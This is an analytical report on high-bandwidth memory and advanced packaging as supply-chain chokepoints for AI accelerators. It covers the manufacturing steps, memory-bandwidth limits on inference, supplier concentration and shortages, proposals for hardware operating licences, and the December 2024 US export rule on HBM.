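# High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging as chokepoints for AI accelerators

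## What are high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and why control them?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of thin DRAM dies stacked and placed directly beside a processor. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers, and a die is a single piece of silicon circuitry. Advanced packaging joins several dies in one package through wiring far denser than a circuit board allows. Nearly every leading AI accelerator, meaning a chip package built to train or run AI models, depends on both. In accelerators such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, a logic die does the arithmetic and several stacks of HBM hold the data.

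Memory makes up a large part of an accelerator's cost. In *Export Controls and HBM* (December 2024), Ray Wang attributed half the cost of Nvidia's H100 accelerator, introduced in 2022, to HBM, another 40% to logic fabrication and advanced packaging together, and the rest to circuit boards and other materials.

Policymakers care about these two stages because accelerators are made in more than one factory. Memory makers produce HBM separately, and a packaging firm later joins it to the logic die. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) points out that this lets a government target the memory by itself. The United States did so in December 2024, when it restricted sales of HBM to China. A more speculative idea is to use the same stages for a rule requiring accelerators to carry circuitry that slows or stops them when they lack a valid permission. Whether either rule can work depends on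 who carries out each manufacturing step and in what order.

### From wafer to finished accelerator

Nvidia designs its accelerators and hires other companies to make them. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* names TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, and Samsung as the producers of its wafers, the silicon discs on which a factory prints many dies at once. According to Wang, TSMC both makes the H100's logic die and does the packaging. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

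HBM begins as a fairly normal DRAM wafer, but its dies have through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical metal-filled holes that carry power and signals to the layer above. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the extra steps. Etching machines cut the holes, and deposition and plating machines fill them. Grinders then thin the wafer until the metal shows, while a temporary carrier wafer holds the fragile silicon flat. The maker adds tiny bumps to both faces so that each die can connect to those above and below it. Only the top die of a stack can do without vias and a second set of bumps. The vias take up room, which greatly reduces density. SK Hynix fits 0.296 gigabits into a square millimetre of one of its ordinary DDR4 dies, but only 0.16 gigabits into the same area of HBM3.

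The memory maker then stacks eight or twelve DRAM dies on a base die, the bottom layer that connects the memory to the processor. The market-research firm TrendForce (2025) reports that SK Hynix uses a method called mass reflow molded underfill, while Samsung and Micron use thermal compression with a non-conductive film. SK Hynix's method joins the whole stack in a single heating step and fills the gaps in one moulding step. Thermal compression presses and heats each layer in turn, which takes longer.

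Bonding errors accumulate as a stack gets taller. The vias are about 40 micrometres apart, so the bonding machine has to place each die to within a few micrometres or less. In a simple model from Patel and colleagues, each bond succeeds 99% of the time, so 92% of stacks with eight bonds work, and about 89% of stacks with twelve (they print 87%, but 0.99 to the twelfth power is 0.886). Real yields fall faster because small flaws that are harmless in a short stack can ruin a tall one.

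Up to HBM3E, the generation before the current one, memory makers produced the base die themselves on their DRAM lines. For HBM4, SK Hynix buys base dies that TSMC makes on a 12-nanometre-class logic process, while Samsung makes its own on a 4-nanometre process, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026). TrendForce reported that Micron planned to stay with DRAM technology for HBM4 and move to TSMC with HBM4E. TSMC, which already makes most leading logic dies, therefore now also makes part of the memory used with them. SK Hynix is reportedly considering Intel as a second source, partly because TSMC's base dies may cost three to four times as much as SK Hynix's own DRAM dies.

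A finished memory stack has to be wired to a logic die. One HBM3E stack needs more than a thousand separate wires to the processor, according to Patel and colleagues, too many for a circuit board or for the substrate under a normal chip. Manufacturers therefore place the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer that carries the dense wiring. The stacks also have to sit against the edge of the logic die, because longer wires are slower and use more energy. Other connections usually take up two of the die's four edges, so memory makers build upwards because there is little room to spread sideways.

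TSMC's process for this step is called Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate, or CoWoS, and the name more or less gives the order of work. As WikiChip sets it out for the original version, the packager bonds the dies to a wafer of interposers through microbumps and thins the wafer from below until its vias show. It then adds larger solder bumps underneath, cuts the wafer into single units and bonds each unit to a package substrate. TSMC's *CoWoS*, the company's own description, lists three versions:

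- CoWoS-S has an interposer of solid silicon, up to about 2,700 square millimetres, or 3.3 times the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure.
- CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper.
- CoWoS-L sets small silicon bridges into a moulded interposer, so that dense wiring runs only where dies need it and the package can grow larger.

Other firms can do parts of this work. DIGITIMES's 2024 article *Chinese manufacturers to benefit from CoWoS-like structures and TSMC order surplus* reports that UMC and GlobalFoundries can make silicon interposers. According to the same article, customers are wary of switching because a failed package cannot be taken apart and repaired economically, so a packager with poor yields wastes good memory and logic. TSMC still does most of the delicate chip-on-wafer work, according to TrendForce.

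The substrate comes from specialist suppliers. Flora Wang, in *Nvidia's Taiwan inner circle powers up for the Blackwell era*, named Unimicron as Nvidia's supplier of CoWoS substrates in 2025, and SPIL and KYEC among the companies that package and test its chips. SPIL, part of the ASE group, is an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) company. Nvidia also lists these companies as partners for Vera Rubin, its newest generation of systems, along with Kinsus, another substrate maker. KYEC's business is testing dies while they are still on the wafer, then the finished package, and then the chip running in a working system, TVBS reports. It also does burn-in, which runs chips hot and at high power so that weak units fail before they reach customers. TrendForce reports that KYEC is raising capacity by 30% to 50% in 2026. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron then assemble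 the final products.

Packaging joins the logic die and the memory into a working accelerator. Before that stage, a smuggler, an inspector or a regulator would find only separate components. Afterwards, removing the memory requires desoldering it.

### The memory wall

Buyers pay so much for high-bandwidth memory because processors' arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory's ability to supply them with data. According to AI Frontiers, William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1994, and it has grown since. Between Nvidia's A100 of 2020 and its much newer B200, arithmetic speed rose about sevenfold, while memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second, rose only about fourfold (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*).

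Language models run into this wall in a particularly direct way. A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. To produce each token, the accelerator has to read essentially all the model's parameters, the numbers that training has fixed, out of HBM. (Some models activate only a portion of their parameters for each token, and for those only that portion counts.) Take a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, so 70 gigabytes in all, on an H100 with a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second:

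3,350 gigabytes per second ÷ 70 gigabytes per token ≈ 48 tokens per second

That is the limit for one stream of text, and faster arithmetic would not raise it. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so each token requires 140 billion operations. *Inference Arithmetic*, a technical walk-through of such calculations, uses figures that match a pair of H100s and work out to about 1,980 trillion operations per second for each chip. At that rate the logic die could produce about 14,000 tokens a second, so with one user it is idle well over 99% of the time.

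The same division gives the ceiling for other accelerators. The bandwidths below come from Patel and Singh, except Rubin's, which comes from CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*.

| Accelerator | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | Ceiling for one stream, 70 GB model (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Trainium2 | 2.9 | 41 |
| Nvidia H100 | 3.35 | 48 |
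| Nvidia H200 | 4.8 | 69 |
| AMD MI300X | 5.3 | 76 |
| Google TPU v7 | 7.37 | 105 |
| Nvidia B200 | 8.0 | 114 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 22 | 314 |

Software can also change this ceiling. Storing each parameter in half a byte doubles every number in the table, and storing it in two bytes halves them. Patel and Singh note that going from two bytes to half a byte gains about as much as moving from the A100 to the B200. A country short of good HBM would presumably rely heavily on this technique, though its rivals can use it too.

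These are upper limits, and real systems can fall far below them. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters serving a single user, and compared each step with the time that memory traffic alone would need. The H100 ran at 19% to 31% of the speed its bandwidth allows. The L4, a cheaper Nvidia card with far less bandwidth, reached 35% to 81%. So for small models on fast hardware, something other than memory traffic takes up most of the time, and doubling the bandwidth would not double the speed. A 70-billion-parameter model should come closer to its limit, because reading the weights takes nearly ten times as long and fixed delays are a smaller share of the total, but the experiment did not cover models of that size.

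#### Many users at once

Commercial services usually batch requests, so the accelerator reads each parameter once and uses it to compute many users' next tokens. With ten users, one pass through the 70 gigabytes yields ten tokens, which raises the ceiling for the whole machine to 480 tokens per second, though each user still gets at most 48. Nvidia describes this to developers as a rise in arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte of memory moved. *Inference Arithmetic* calculates that, with one-byte parameters, arithmetic becomes the limit above about 295 tokens processed at once, and extra bandwidth then goes unused.

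Batching only partly gets around the memory wall, because each user needs a separate key-value cache, a running record of the conversation that the model consults for each new token. For Llama 3 70B, a widely used open model of the size in the example, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 1.3 gigabytes after about 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes after 128,000, at two bytes per value. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM. The parameters take up 70, and the remaining 10 can hold the caches for about seven conversations of 4,000 tokens each, far fewer than 295. To batch more, an operator has to spread the model over several accelerators, which means buying more HBM.

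Long conversations also slow responses for each user, because the accelerator must read the cache again at every step. At 3.35 terabytes per second, reading 43 gigabytes of cache and 70 gigabytes of parameters for each token limits output to about 30 tokens a second. Batching does not help with the cache reads, because users do not share a cache. Patel and colleagues add that reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, have pushed operators towards smaller, less economical batches. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Kozyrakis 2025), a study of theoretical limits from Nvidia's research arm, finds that high bandwidth is critical to the speed each user gets.

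#### Reading prompts, and training

Some tasks, such as reading a prompt, depend much less on memory. The model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, so it uses each parameter it loads from memory in many calculations. *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that Qwen3, a Chinese open model, needs roughly 100 times more bytes per operation when writing than when reading.

Training falls in between. In pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text, the accelerator reads the parameters from HBM and writes out the intermediate results of each layer. It later reads those results back to calculate how each parameter should change, and stores the corrections along with running statistics about them. All of this data crosses the memory connection at every step. Patel and colleagues still judge that arithmetic is more often the limit in training, because training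 does more computing for each byte it moves. They think reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and learns from the ones that score well, is shifting the balance toward bandwidth, because producing the attempts is ordinary text generation. They give no figures for how training time divides between pre-training and reinforcement learning, so the size of the shift is hard to judge.

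AI Frontiers goes further, arguing that a company stuck with an older generation of HBM makes an inferior product however fast its processors are. That seems right for serving long answers to many users, but it is too strong for reading prompts and pre-training, at least while the memory can supply data fast enough to keep the processors busy. Cutting off HBM would hurt a rival's AI industry, but some kinds of work would suffer much more than others.

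### Two meanings of "licence"

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled item. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China its H20 accelerator, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or chip-to-chip bandwidth. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. In August 2025 the government granted licences for some customers, and sales under them brought in about $60 million. In February 2026 it licensed small amounts of the more powerful H200, on condition that each unit first be inspected in the United States.

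All this happens before the goods are shipped. A licence can set conditions on how the buyer installs and uses a chip, according to Nvidia's report, but the chip will run for anyone who plugs it in.

An operating licence would be a digital message, signed with a secret key, that an accelerator must hold and periodically renew to keep running at full speed. The accelerator could check that a signature is genuine but could not forge one. If the licence were not renewed, hardware inside the package would slow or stop the accelerator. A smuggled accelerator would still depend on whoever signs the licences, and a legally sold one could lose its permission to run years later.

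Milder proposals to restrain AI through its hardware include making owners register their chips or prove where the chips are. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, cites both as earlier ideas for pausing AI development. His essay *d/acc* (January 2025) describes what he calls a more advanced approach. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of the three should have no military ties. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to buy time to prepare. He offers this as a fallback in case rules on legal liability for AI harms prove too weak.

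In Buterin's version, every device needs the same three signatures, so nobody could authorise one accelerator without authorising all of them. This is meant to stop governments from quietly exempting their own armed forces. He contrasts this with export controls, which rely on trusting one's own side and distrusting the other. But the scheme could not switch off a smuggler's accelerators while leaving a hospital's running, and any one of the three signing bodies could shut down every accelerator in the world by refusing to sign. An operating licence tied to individual chips would allow finer control, but it would also give the issuer a power over particular customers that Buterin's design tries to rule out.

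Buterin concedes that any such scheme is temporary, because he thinks what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. Factories would also have to put the trusted chip into every accelerator, and someone would have to check that they did. Buterin suggests random inspections, but inspecting accelerators once they are spread across the world's data centres is a large job. It would be far easier to check them at a stage of production that nearly all of them pass through.

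### What makes a good chokepoint

A chokepoint is a stage of production with few suppliers and no quick substitute, so a rule on those suppliers covers nearly all the output. The number of suppliers matters because a regulator can negotiate with, audit and punish three companies, but can't do any of this well with three hundred. HBM looks promising by this measure because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron together make 97% of it, according to AI Frontiers. It also matters which governments have jurisdiction over the suppliers, because the US can enforce a rule more easily on a firm in Ohio than on one in Seoul.

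A product with few suppliers is not a chokepoint if buyers can readily find an alternative. They might turn to a new competitor, an older product that still does the job, or a design that avoids the part altogether. Some accelerators work without HBM, for example, but this requires using many more chips. Buyers can also draw on stockpiles. Whether a part is a chokepoint therefore depends on how long buyers would need to find a way around a restriction. Six months would be an inconvenience, whereas five years could outlast several generations of AI models.

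Controls also work better when the product has few other uses. If most of a factory's output goes into phones and cars, a rule aimed at AI either burdens all those buyers or needs exemptions, which AI buyers can exploit. The uses of HBM and advanced packaging have both narrowed over time. The first CoWoS packages mostly held large reprogrammable chips, according to WikiChip, and the first product with HBM was an AMD graphics card for video games in 2015. AI now drives demand for both. Ordinary DRAM would be a much worse target by this measure, as would logic fabrication as a whole, since the same plants make processors for phones.

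Last, the supplier must be able to tell what it is helping to make. A memory maker knows how many stacks it sells and who buys them, but the same stack can go into a licensed accelerator or an illicit one. AI Frontiers reports that in late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies apparently attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove it. A packager can tell more because it handles both the logic die and the memory, but it does not necessarily know what the die's circuits do. Knowing the customer may be enough for an export control, but a requirement to install licence-enforcing hardware also needs someone to confirm that the circuitry is there and works.

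## How concentrated are memory and packaging compared with logic fabrication?

Logic fabrication is the most concentrated of the three stages by the leading supplier's share. TSMC does about 90% of global advanced-node fabrication, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI supply chain. TSMC also has roughly 70% of the capacity for the advanced packaging that accelerators need, and the largest HBM maker has about half of the HBM market. Memory and packaging differ from logic mainly in who buys the output. Nearly all HBM and CoWoS (TSMC's advanced packaging) capacity goes into AI accelerators, while most advanced logic wafers go into other products.

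### The three HBM makers

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) estimates each company's share of HBM revenue by quarter:

| Quarter | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| Q3 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| Q4 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Q1 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Q2 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

In Counterpoint's figures, the three firms account for all HBM revenue, whereas AI Frontiers put their share of HBM wafers at 97% in February 2026. A Chinese maker of older, cheaper HBM could explain the difference, since it could produce some of the wafers but earn hardly any of the revenue.

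The ranking of the three suppliers is changing with the move to HBM4. SK Hynix led in HBM3E, which still brought in most HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung began mass shipments of HBM4 in February 2026. According to TrendForce research reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026), problems with data signals in SK Hynix's HBM4 delayed customers' approval and pushed volume production into the third quarter. Counterpoint expects Samsung to become the largest HBM supplier in 2027, according to *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (凤凰网, 2026). UBS forecasts that Samsung will ship 41% of HBM bits that year and SK Hynix 39%, leaving about a fifth for everyone else.

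Bernstein, an investment bank, thinks Samsung already moved ahead in the third quarter of 2026, with HBM sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. It based this on Korean statistics for HBM exports from the province where Samsung packages its stacks and the two provinces where SK Hynix produces. This isn't settled, because Bernstein and Counterpoint disagree about the second quarter as well as the third. Bernstein's growth rates, 33% for Samsung and 11% for SK Hynix, imply second-quarter sales of about $6.5 billion and $6.8 billion, nearly a tie, while Counterpoint had SK Hynix 50% larger than Samsung in that quarter.

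For a regulator, the suppliers' ranking matters less than their number. There are now two large suppliers and a sizeable third. A rule on SK Hynix alone would have covered 64% of sales in mid-2025 but only half of sales a year later, and its customers could have gone to Samsung. An effective rule has to bind all three suppliers, two of which are Korean.

### Packaging capacity

TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS capacity, so every monthly figure is an estimate by analysts, equipment suppliers or the press. The first three rows below come from Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*. The equipment makers' figures come from 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). The main estimate for 2026 comes from a Taiwanese newspaper, as relayed in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026).

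| Year | TSMC's CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) | Equipment makers' figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | a little over 30,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 (forecast) | 70,000 |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 (forecast) | over 130,000 by year-end |
| 2027 | – | about 200,000 (target) |

TSMC's own forecast fits this series. TrendForce reports that in May 2026 TSMC forecast CoWoS capacity growth of more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. At 80% a year, capacity would grow almost 19-fold over those five years, so 200,000 wafers in 2027 would imply roughly 10,000 in 2022, which is plausible given the estimate for 2023.

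Forecasts have tended to be too low. In mid-2025 DIGITIMES projected 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and thought a shortage fairly unlikely. The latest estimates are nearly 50% higher, and capacity is still short. Forecasts for later years vary widely. Some in the market hope for 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of 2027, while AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 260,000 as TSMC's plan for 2028.

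These figures count wafers of interposers, and the number of accelerators per wafer is falling. A standard 300-millimetre wafer, with an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, could hold at most 26 interposers of 2,700 square millimetres, the limit for CoWoS-S, by area alone. TSMC now mass-produces packages about 5.5 times the size of a single lithography exposure, or about 4,500 square millimetres, and at most 15 of those would fit. Doubling the number of wafers therefore less than doubles the number of accelerators, although each one is more powerful.

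#### Packagers other than TSMC

TrendForce's June 2026 report puts new capacity at TSMC's OSAT partners at 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month and the industry total at approaching 200,000, which would give TSMC between two-thirds and three-quarters of the total. The report doesn't break down the new capacity by partner. DIGITIMES reports that Amkor, an American OSAT company, and ASE's SPIL have orders from Nvidia, and that SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese firm, has orders from Huawei. AsiaAI.FYI lists UMC and Amkor among the companies taking work that TSMC lacks the capacity to do.

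Intel offers a different process, EMIB-T, and is pitching it to customers such as Google and Amazon for their custom chips. EMIB places small silicon bridges inside the substrate and needs no full-size interposer, so counts of interposer wafers would exclude Intel's capacity.

The partners are probably less independent than their share of capacity suggests. TSMC keeps most of the chip-on-wafer work, and some of the partners' lines may only attach finished interposers to substrates. DIGITIMES expected only about 8% of high-end cloud accelerators to use CoWoS-like processes in 2025, but forecast that these processes would make up 28% of combined capacity in 2026.

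TSMC's lead is greater for the largest packages. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that he believed no other company was mass-producing packages at five times the exposure limit (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). TSMC is developing versions at nine and fourteen times. The designer of a very large accelerator may still have only TSMC to choose from, although the choice of packagers for smaller ones is growing.

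### Where the output goes

Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI accelerators, took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value in 2025. But they took only about 12% of advanced logic production, meaning wafers made on 3- to 5-nanometre processes.

Epoch first allows for production time, assuming that a factory makes the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. The HBM has to arrive before packaging starts. Epoch therefore compares the accelerators of 2025 with logic wafers made from about September 2024 to August 2025, and with HBM from about November 2024 to November 2025.

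It then estimates the total supply in each period:

- For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, then scales up to include TSMC's competitors. This gives 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers.
- For HBM, it starts from Micron's estimates of the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and arrives at $31.6 billion.
- For CoWoS, it draws straight lines between year-end capacity estimates like those in the table above, which gives 580,000 to 625,000 wafers.

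On the demand side, Epoch uses financial filings and analysts' reports to estimate how many accelerators each company sold. For Nvidia and AMD, it adds changes in inventory, because unsold chips also use memory and packaging. It converts units into wafers and memory using each chip's die size, its HBM capacity, the number of packages per wafer and the share of parts that work.

Many of these inputs are uncertain, because companies don't publish unit sales by accelerator and the die sizes and yields are partly guesswork. Epoch therefore gives each input a range and a most likely value. It then draws a random value for every input, calculates the shares, and repeats this many times. It publishes the median and a 90% interval, which reflects only the ranges that Epoch chose. Epoch also assumes that half of the unfinished chips in inventory are bare logic dies and half already have memory and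 packaging. It leaves out Google's and Amazon's inventories, which probably makes their consumption look slightly too small.

None of this changes the main result, because the logic estimate would have to be too low by a factor of seven to match the other two. A separate forecast from SemiMedia (2025) also supports the packaging result, with Nvidia accounting for 63% of CoWoS demand in 2025, Broadcom 13%, and AMD and Marvell 8% each. Broadcom and Marvell help design custom accelerators for cloud companies, including Google and Amazon.

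| Stage | Largest supplier | Share used by the four designers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | SK Hynix, 50% of revenue (Q2 2026) | over 90% |
| CoWoS and similar packaging | TSMC, about 70% of capacity (2026) | over 90% (CoWoS only) |
| Advanced logic | TSMC, about 90% | about 12% |

Epoch infers that packaging and memory were the main limits on accelerator production in 2025. The packaging figure supports this because it is a share of capacity, and if four customers used over 90% of capacity, there was little to spare. The HBM figure is weaker evidence. It is a share of the market's value, and accelerators would account for most HBM sales even in a glut, since little else uses HBM. A 12% share of logic doesn't prove that TSMC had wafers to spare either, though it does mean AI companies could grow by outbidding makers of other chips.

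#### What this means for a rule

A rule on HBM or CoWoS mostly affects AI accelerators, while a rule on every advanced logic wafer would mostly affect phones, computers and other products, because the four designers received only about one in eight of those wafers. If inspectors had to check each batch at a logic fab, they would spend most of their time on chips the rule was not meant to target.

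A government could limit a rule on logic fabrication to accelerators, because a foundry knows whose design it is making. But the rule would need a definition of an accelerator die that designers could not easily get around. At the packaging stage, the presence of HBM already largely separates accelerators from other chips.

The contrast may weaken. Epoch's 12% covers four chip designers in one year, and AI's demand for logic has grown since. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's 3- and 2-nanometre processes, as well as CoWoS, were in short supply by September 2026. TSMC has since announced another 3-nanometre fab in Taiwan, due to start production in the first half of 2028. Even if the four designers' share doubled, about three-quarters of advanced wafers would still go to other customers.

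Packaging may become less specific to accelerators. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects demand for processors to run AI agents to raise AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027 and reduce Nvidia's share. A packaging rule aimed at accelerators would have to distinguish them from these processors.

### Scarcity and concentration

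A product is scarce when buyers want more than suppliers can currently make. It is concentrated when few companies make it, however much they make. TSMC could build enough capacity to end the CoWoS shortage and still do 70% of the work. Ordinary DRAM shows that the two can even move in opposite directions. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 it became far scarcer, yet the combined share of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron fell from 94% to 87% on Counterpoint's figures, as the Chinese maker CXMT grew from 4% to 10%. (The 95% that CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* gives for the three companies looks out of date.)

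A chokepoint requires concentration, but scarcity also makes a ban on sales to certain customers easier to enforce. A supplier with a waiting list loses little by refusing a banned customer, because it can sell to the next in line, and the refused customer will struggle to find spare stock. Once supply catches up with demand, the supplier has idle machines and a reason to lobby for exemptions. A policy designed during a shortage could therefore look easier to enforce than it will be later.

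CoWoS supply seems to be catching up with demand, though accounts differ. In its June 2026 report, TrendForce put the gap between them at about 20% and expected it to fall to 10% by the end of the year. In July Wei still called capacity "extremely tight" (Flora Wang, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, 2026). A month later He Jun, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, described supply as "very close" to demand (Wallstreetcn, *TSMC's "Mr. CoWoS"*, 2026). TSMC has also reportedly considered raising CoWoS prices by 20% while orders for Nvidia's chips strain its capacity (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*).

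Packaging can at least expand fairly quickly. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives equipment lead times of at least seven to nine months. He Jun said TSMC had doubled its capacity three years in a row. The shortage has also sent customers to Amkor, UMC and Intel. Those companies will keep their new equipment and experience after the shortage ends, which will make packaging less concentrated.

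### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

The memory shortage is taking longer to ease. It began as manufacturers moved production from standard DRAM to HBM for AI data centres. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that DRAM prices rose 50% in the last quarter of 2025. Counterpoint put DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $200 billion, up 369% from a year earlier. Almost all of the increase came from higher prices, since the number of bits shipped had grown by only about 4%.

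CSIS, a Washington think tank, attributes the shortage to manufacturers' preference for HBM. That explanation fits 2025 better than 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, HBM revenue nearly doubled from a year earlier, but revenue from DDR, the standard memory in servers and PCs, rose 500%, and HBM's share of the DRAM market fell. Counterpoint attributes much of this to AI agents, which use CPUs more heavily. Cloud operators used to install four GPUs for each CPU and now install two. Each CPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems also comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as before.

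HBM prices fell over the year to the second quarter of 2026 because HBM3E became cheaper and HBM4 was late, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* (2026). TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) found HBM selling at close to the price of conventional DRAM. If that means price per bit, HBM was a less profitable use of a wafer. SK Hynix's HBM3 holds only 54% as many bits per square millimetre as its DDR4, based on densities from Patel and colleagues, and stacking adds to its cost. SK Hynix moved some capacity meant for HBM4 to ordinary server and low-power memory.

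HBM is thus a specialised product made in factories that can also make ordinary DRAM. Manufacturers can shift wafers towards whichever product is most profitable, so the supply of HBM depends on the price of ordinary memory as well as on AI demand. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) forecasts a sharp rise in HBM prices in 2027, which should lead manufacturers to shift capacity back to HBM.

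Even Nvidia is preparing for a shortage of HBM4E, the next generation of HBM. It had planned to give each Rubin Ultra GPU, due in the second half of 2027, up to a terabyte of HBM. *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026) reports that Nvidia has tested samples with 192 or 256 gigabytes, less than the 288 gigabytes on its current Rubin. Nvidia has not settled the final design.

The memory shortage will ease slowly because memory makers need new factories, and Counterpoint expects the main ones to start production only in 2028. Buyers have responded by signing long contracts. *SK Hynix's record quarter* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the company has agreements with 14 major customers and earned an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter of 2026. Contracts with price caps now cover about half of all DRAM purchases, according to TrendForce data reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위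 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026).

The shortage also creates political pressure against controls. CSIS reports that nine industry associations have asked the US government for help, and that Apple has argued that consumer electronics makers should be allowed to buy Chinese memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron oppose opening the market to Chinese competitors. Additional sales of Chinese memory would help fund a company that is trying to enter the HBM market, so a shortage of ordinary memory could eventually weaken the concentration that HBM controls depend on.

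### Substrates

The next shortage may be in ABF substrates, the layered boards beneath the interposer, named after the insulating film inside them. He Jun expects these substrates to be the second-worst bottleneck in advanced packaging over the coming years, after memory. Larger packages need larger substrates, and once a package exceeds three times the exposure limit, TSMC needs every component to meet car-industry quality standards to keep failures at an acceptable level.

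Customers have begun buying substrates from several suppliers. This causes TSMC some trouble, because substrates from different companies expand and bend differently when heated, but it also makes substrates a less promising target for regulation. Ordinary processors use ABF substrates too, so a regulator would again have to deal with many chips unrelated to AI.

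## What do the US controls of December 2024 on HBM require?

On 2 December 2024, the United States adopted a rule that binds all three major HBM makers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public commented. Exporters had to comply with its HBM provisions from 31 December.

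Rules from 2022 and 2023 covered finished accelerators and the equipment for making advanced chips, but a Chinese chip designer could still buy HBM on the open market and join it to its own logic dies. BIS wanted to stop this because, it wrote, China's domestic accelerators rely on imported HBM. AI Frontiers lists Huawei among the companies that use it.

### The density formula

The rule added entry 3A090.c to the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of goods that may need an export licence. The entry covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This density is the stack's bandwidth divided by its area or, if the stack comes inside a package, the package's bandwidth divided by the package's area. Memory above the threshold counts as HBM even if it does not follow the HBM standards set by JEDEC, an industry body.

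BIS chose bandwidth density because a limit on bandwidth alone would be easy to dodge. If the rule covered only stacks above 500 gigabytes per second, a manufacturer could replace one 800-gigabyte-per-second stack with two stacks of half the area and half the bandwidth, and sell both freely. The actual rule still covers the smaller stacks because each has the same density as the original.

BIS gives no densities for particular products, and The Next Platform complained in *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* that it did not know the stack areas. SK Hynix's HBM3 dies hold about 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, so a 16-gigabit die covers about 100 square millimetres. A stack has about the same area as one of its dies. The table below applies this estimate to every generation, using typical top bandwidths. Since real areas vary, the last column gives the stack area at which the density would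 fall to the limit.

| Generation | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Density at 100 mm² (GB/s per mm²) | Area at which density falls to 2 (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256 | 2.6 | 128 |
| HBM2E | 460 | 4.6 | 230 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 8.2 | 410 |
| HBM3E | about 1,200 | 12 | 600 |

All four generations exceed the limit, and only HBM2 is close to it. This fits BIS's statement that every HBM stack then in production was above the threshold. Other kinds of memory are far below the limit. For example, a GDDR6 graphics-memory chip that supplies 64 gigabytes per second from a package of 168 square millimetres has a density of about 0.4.

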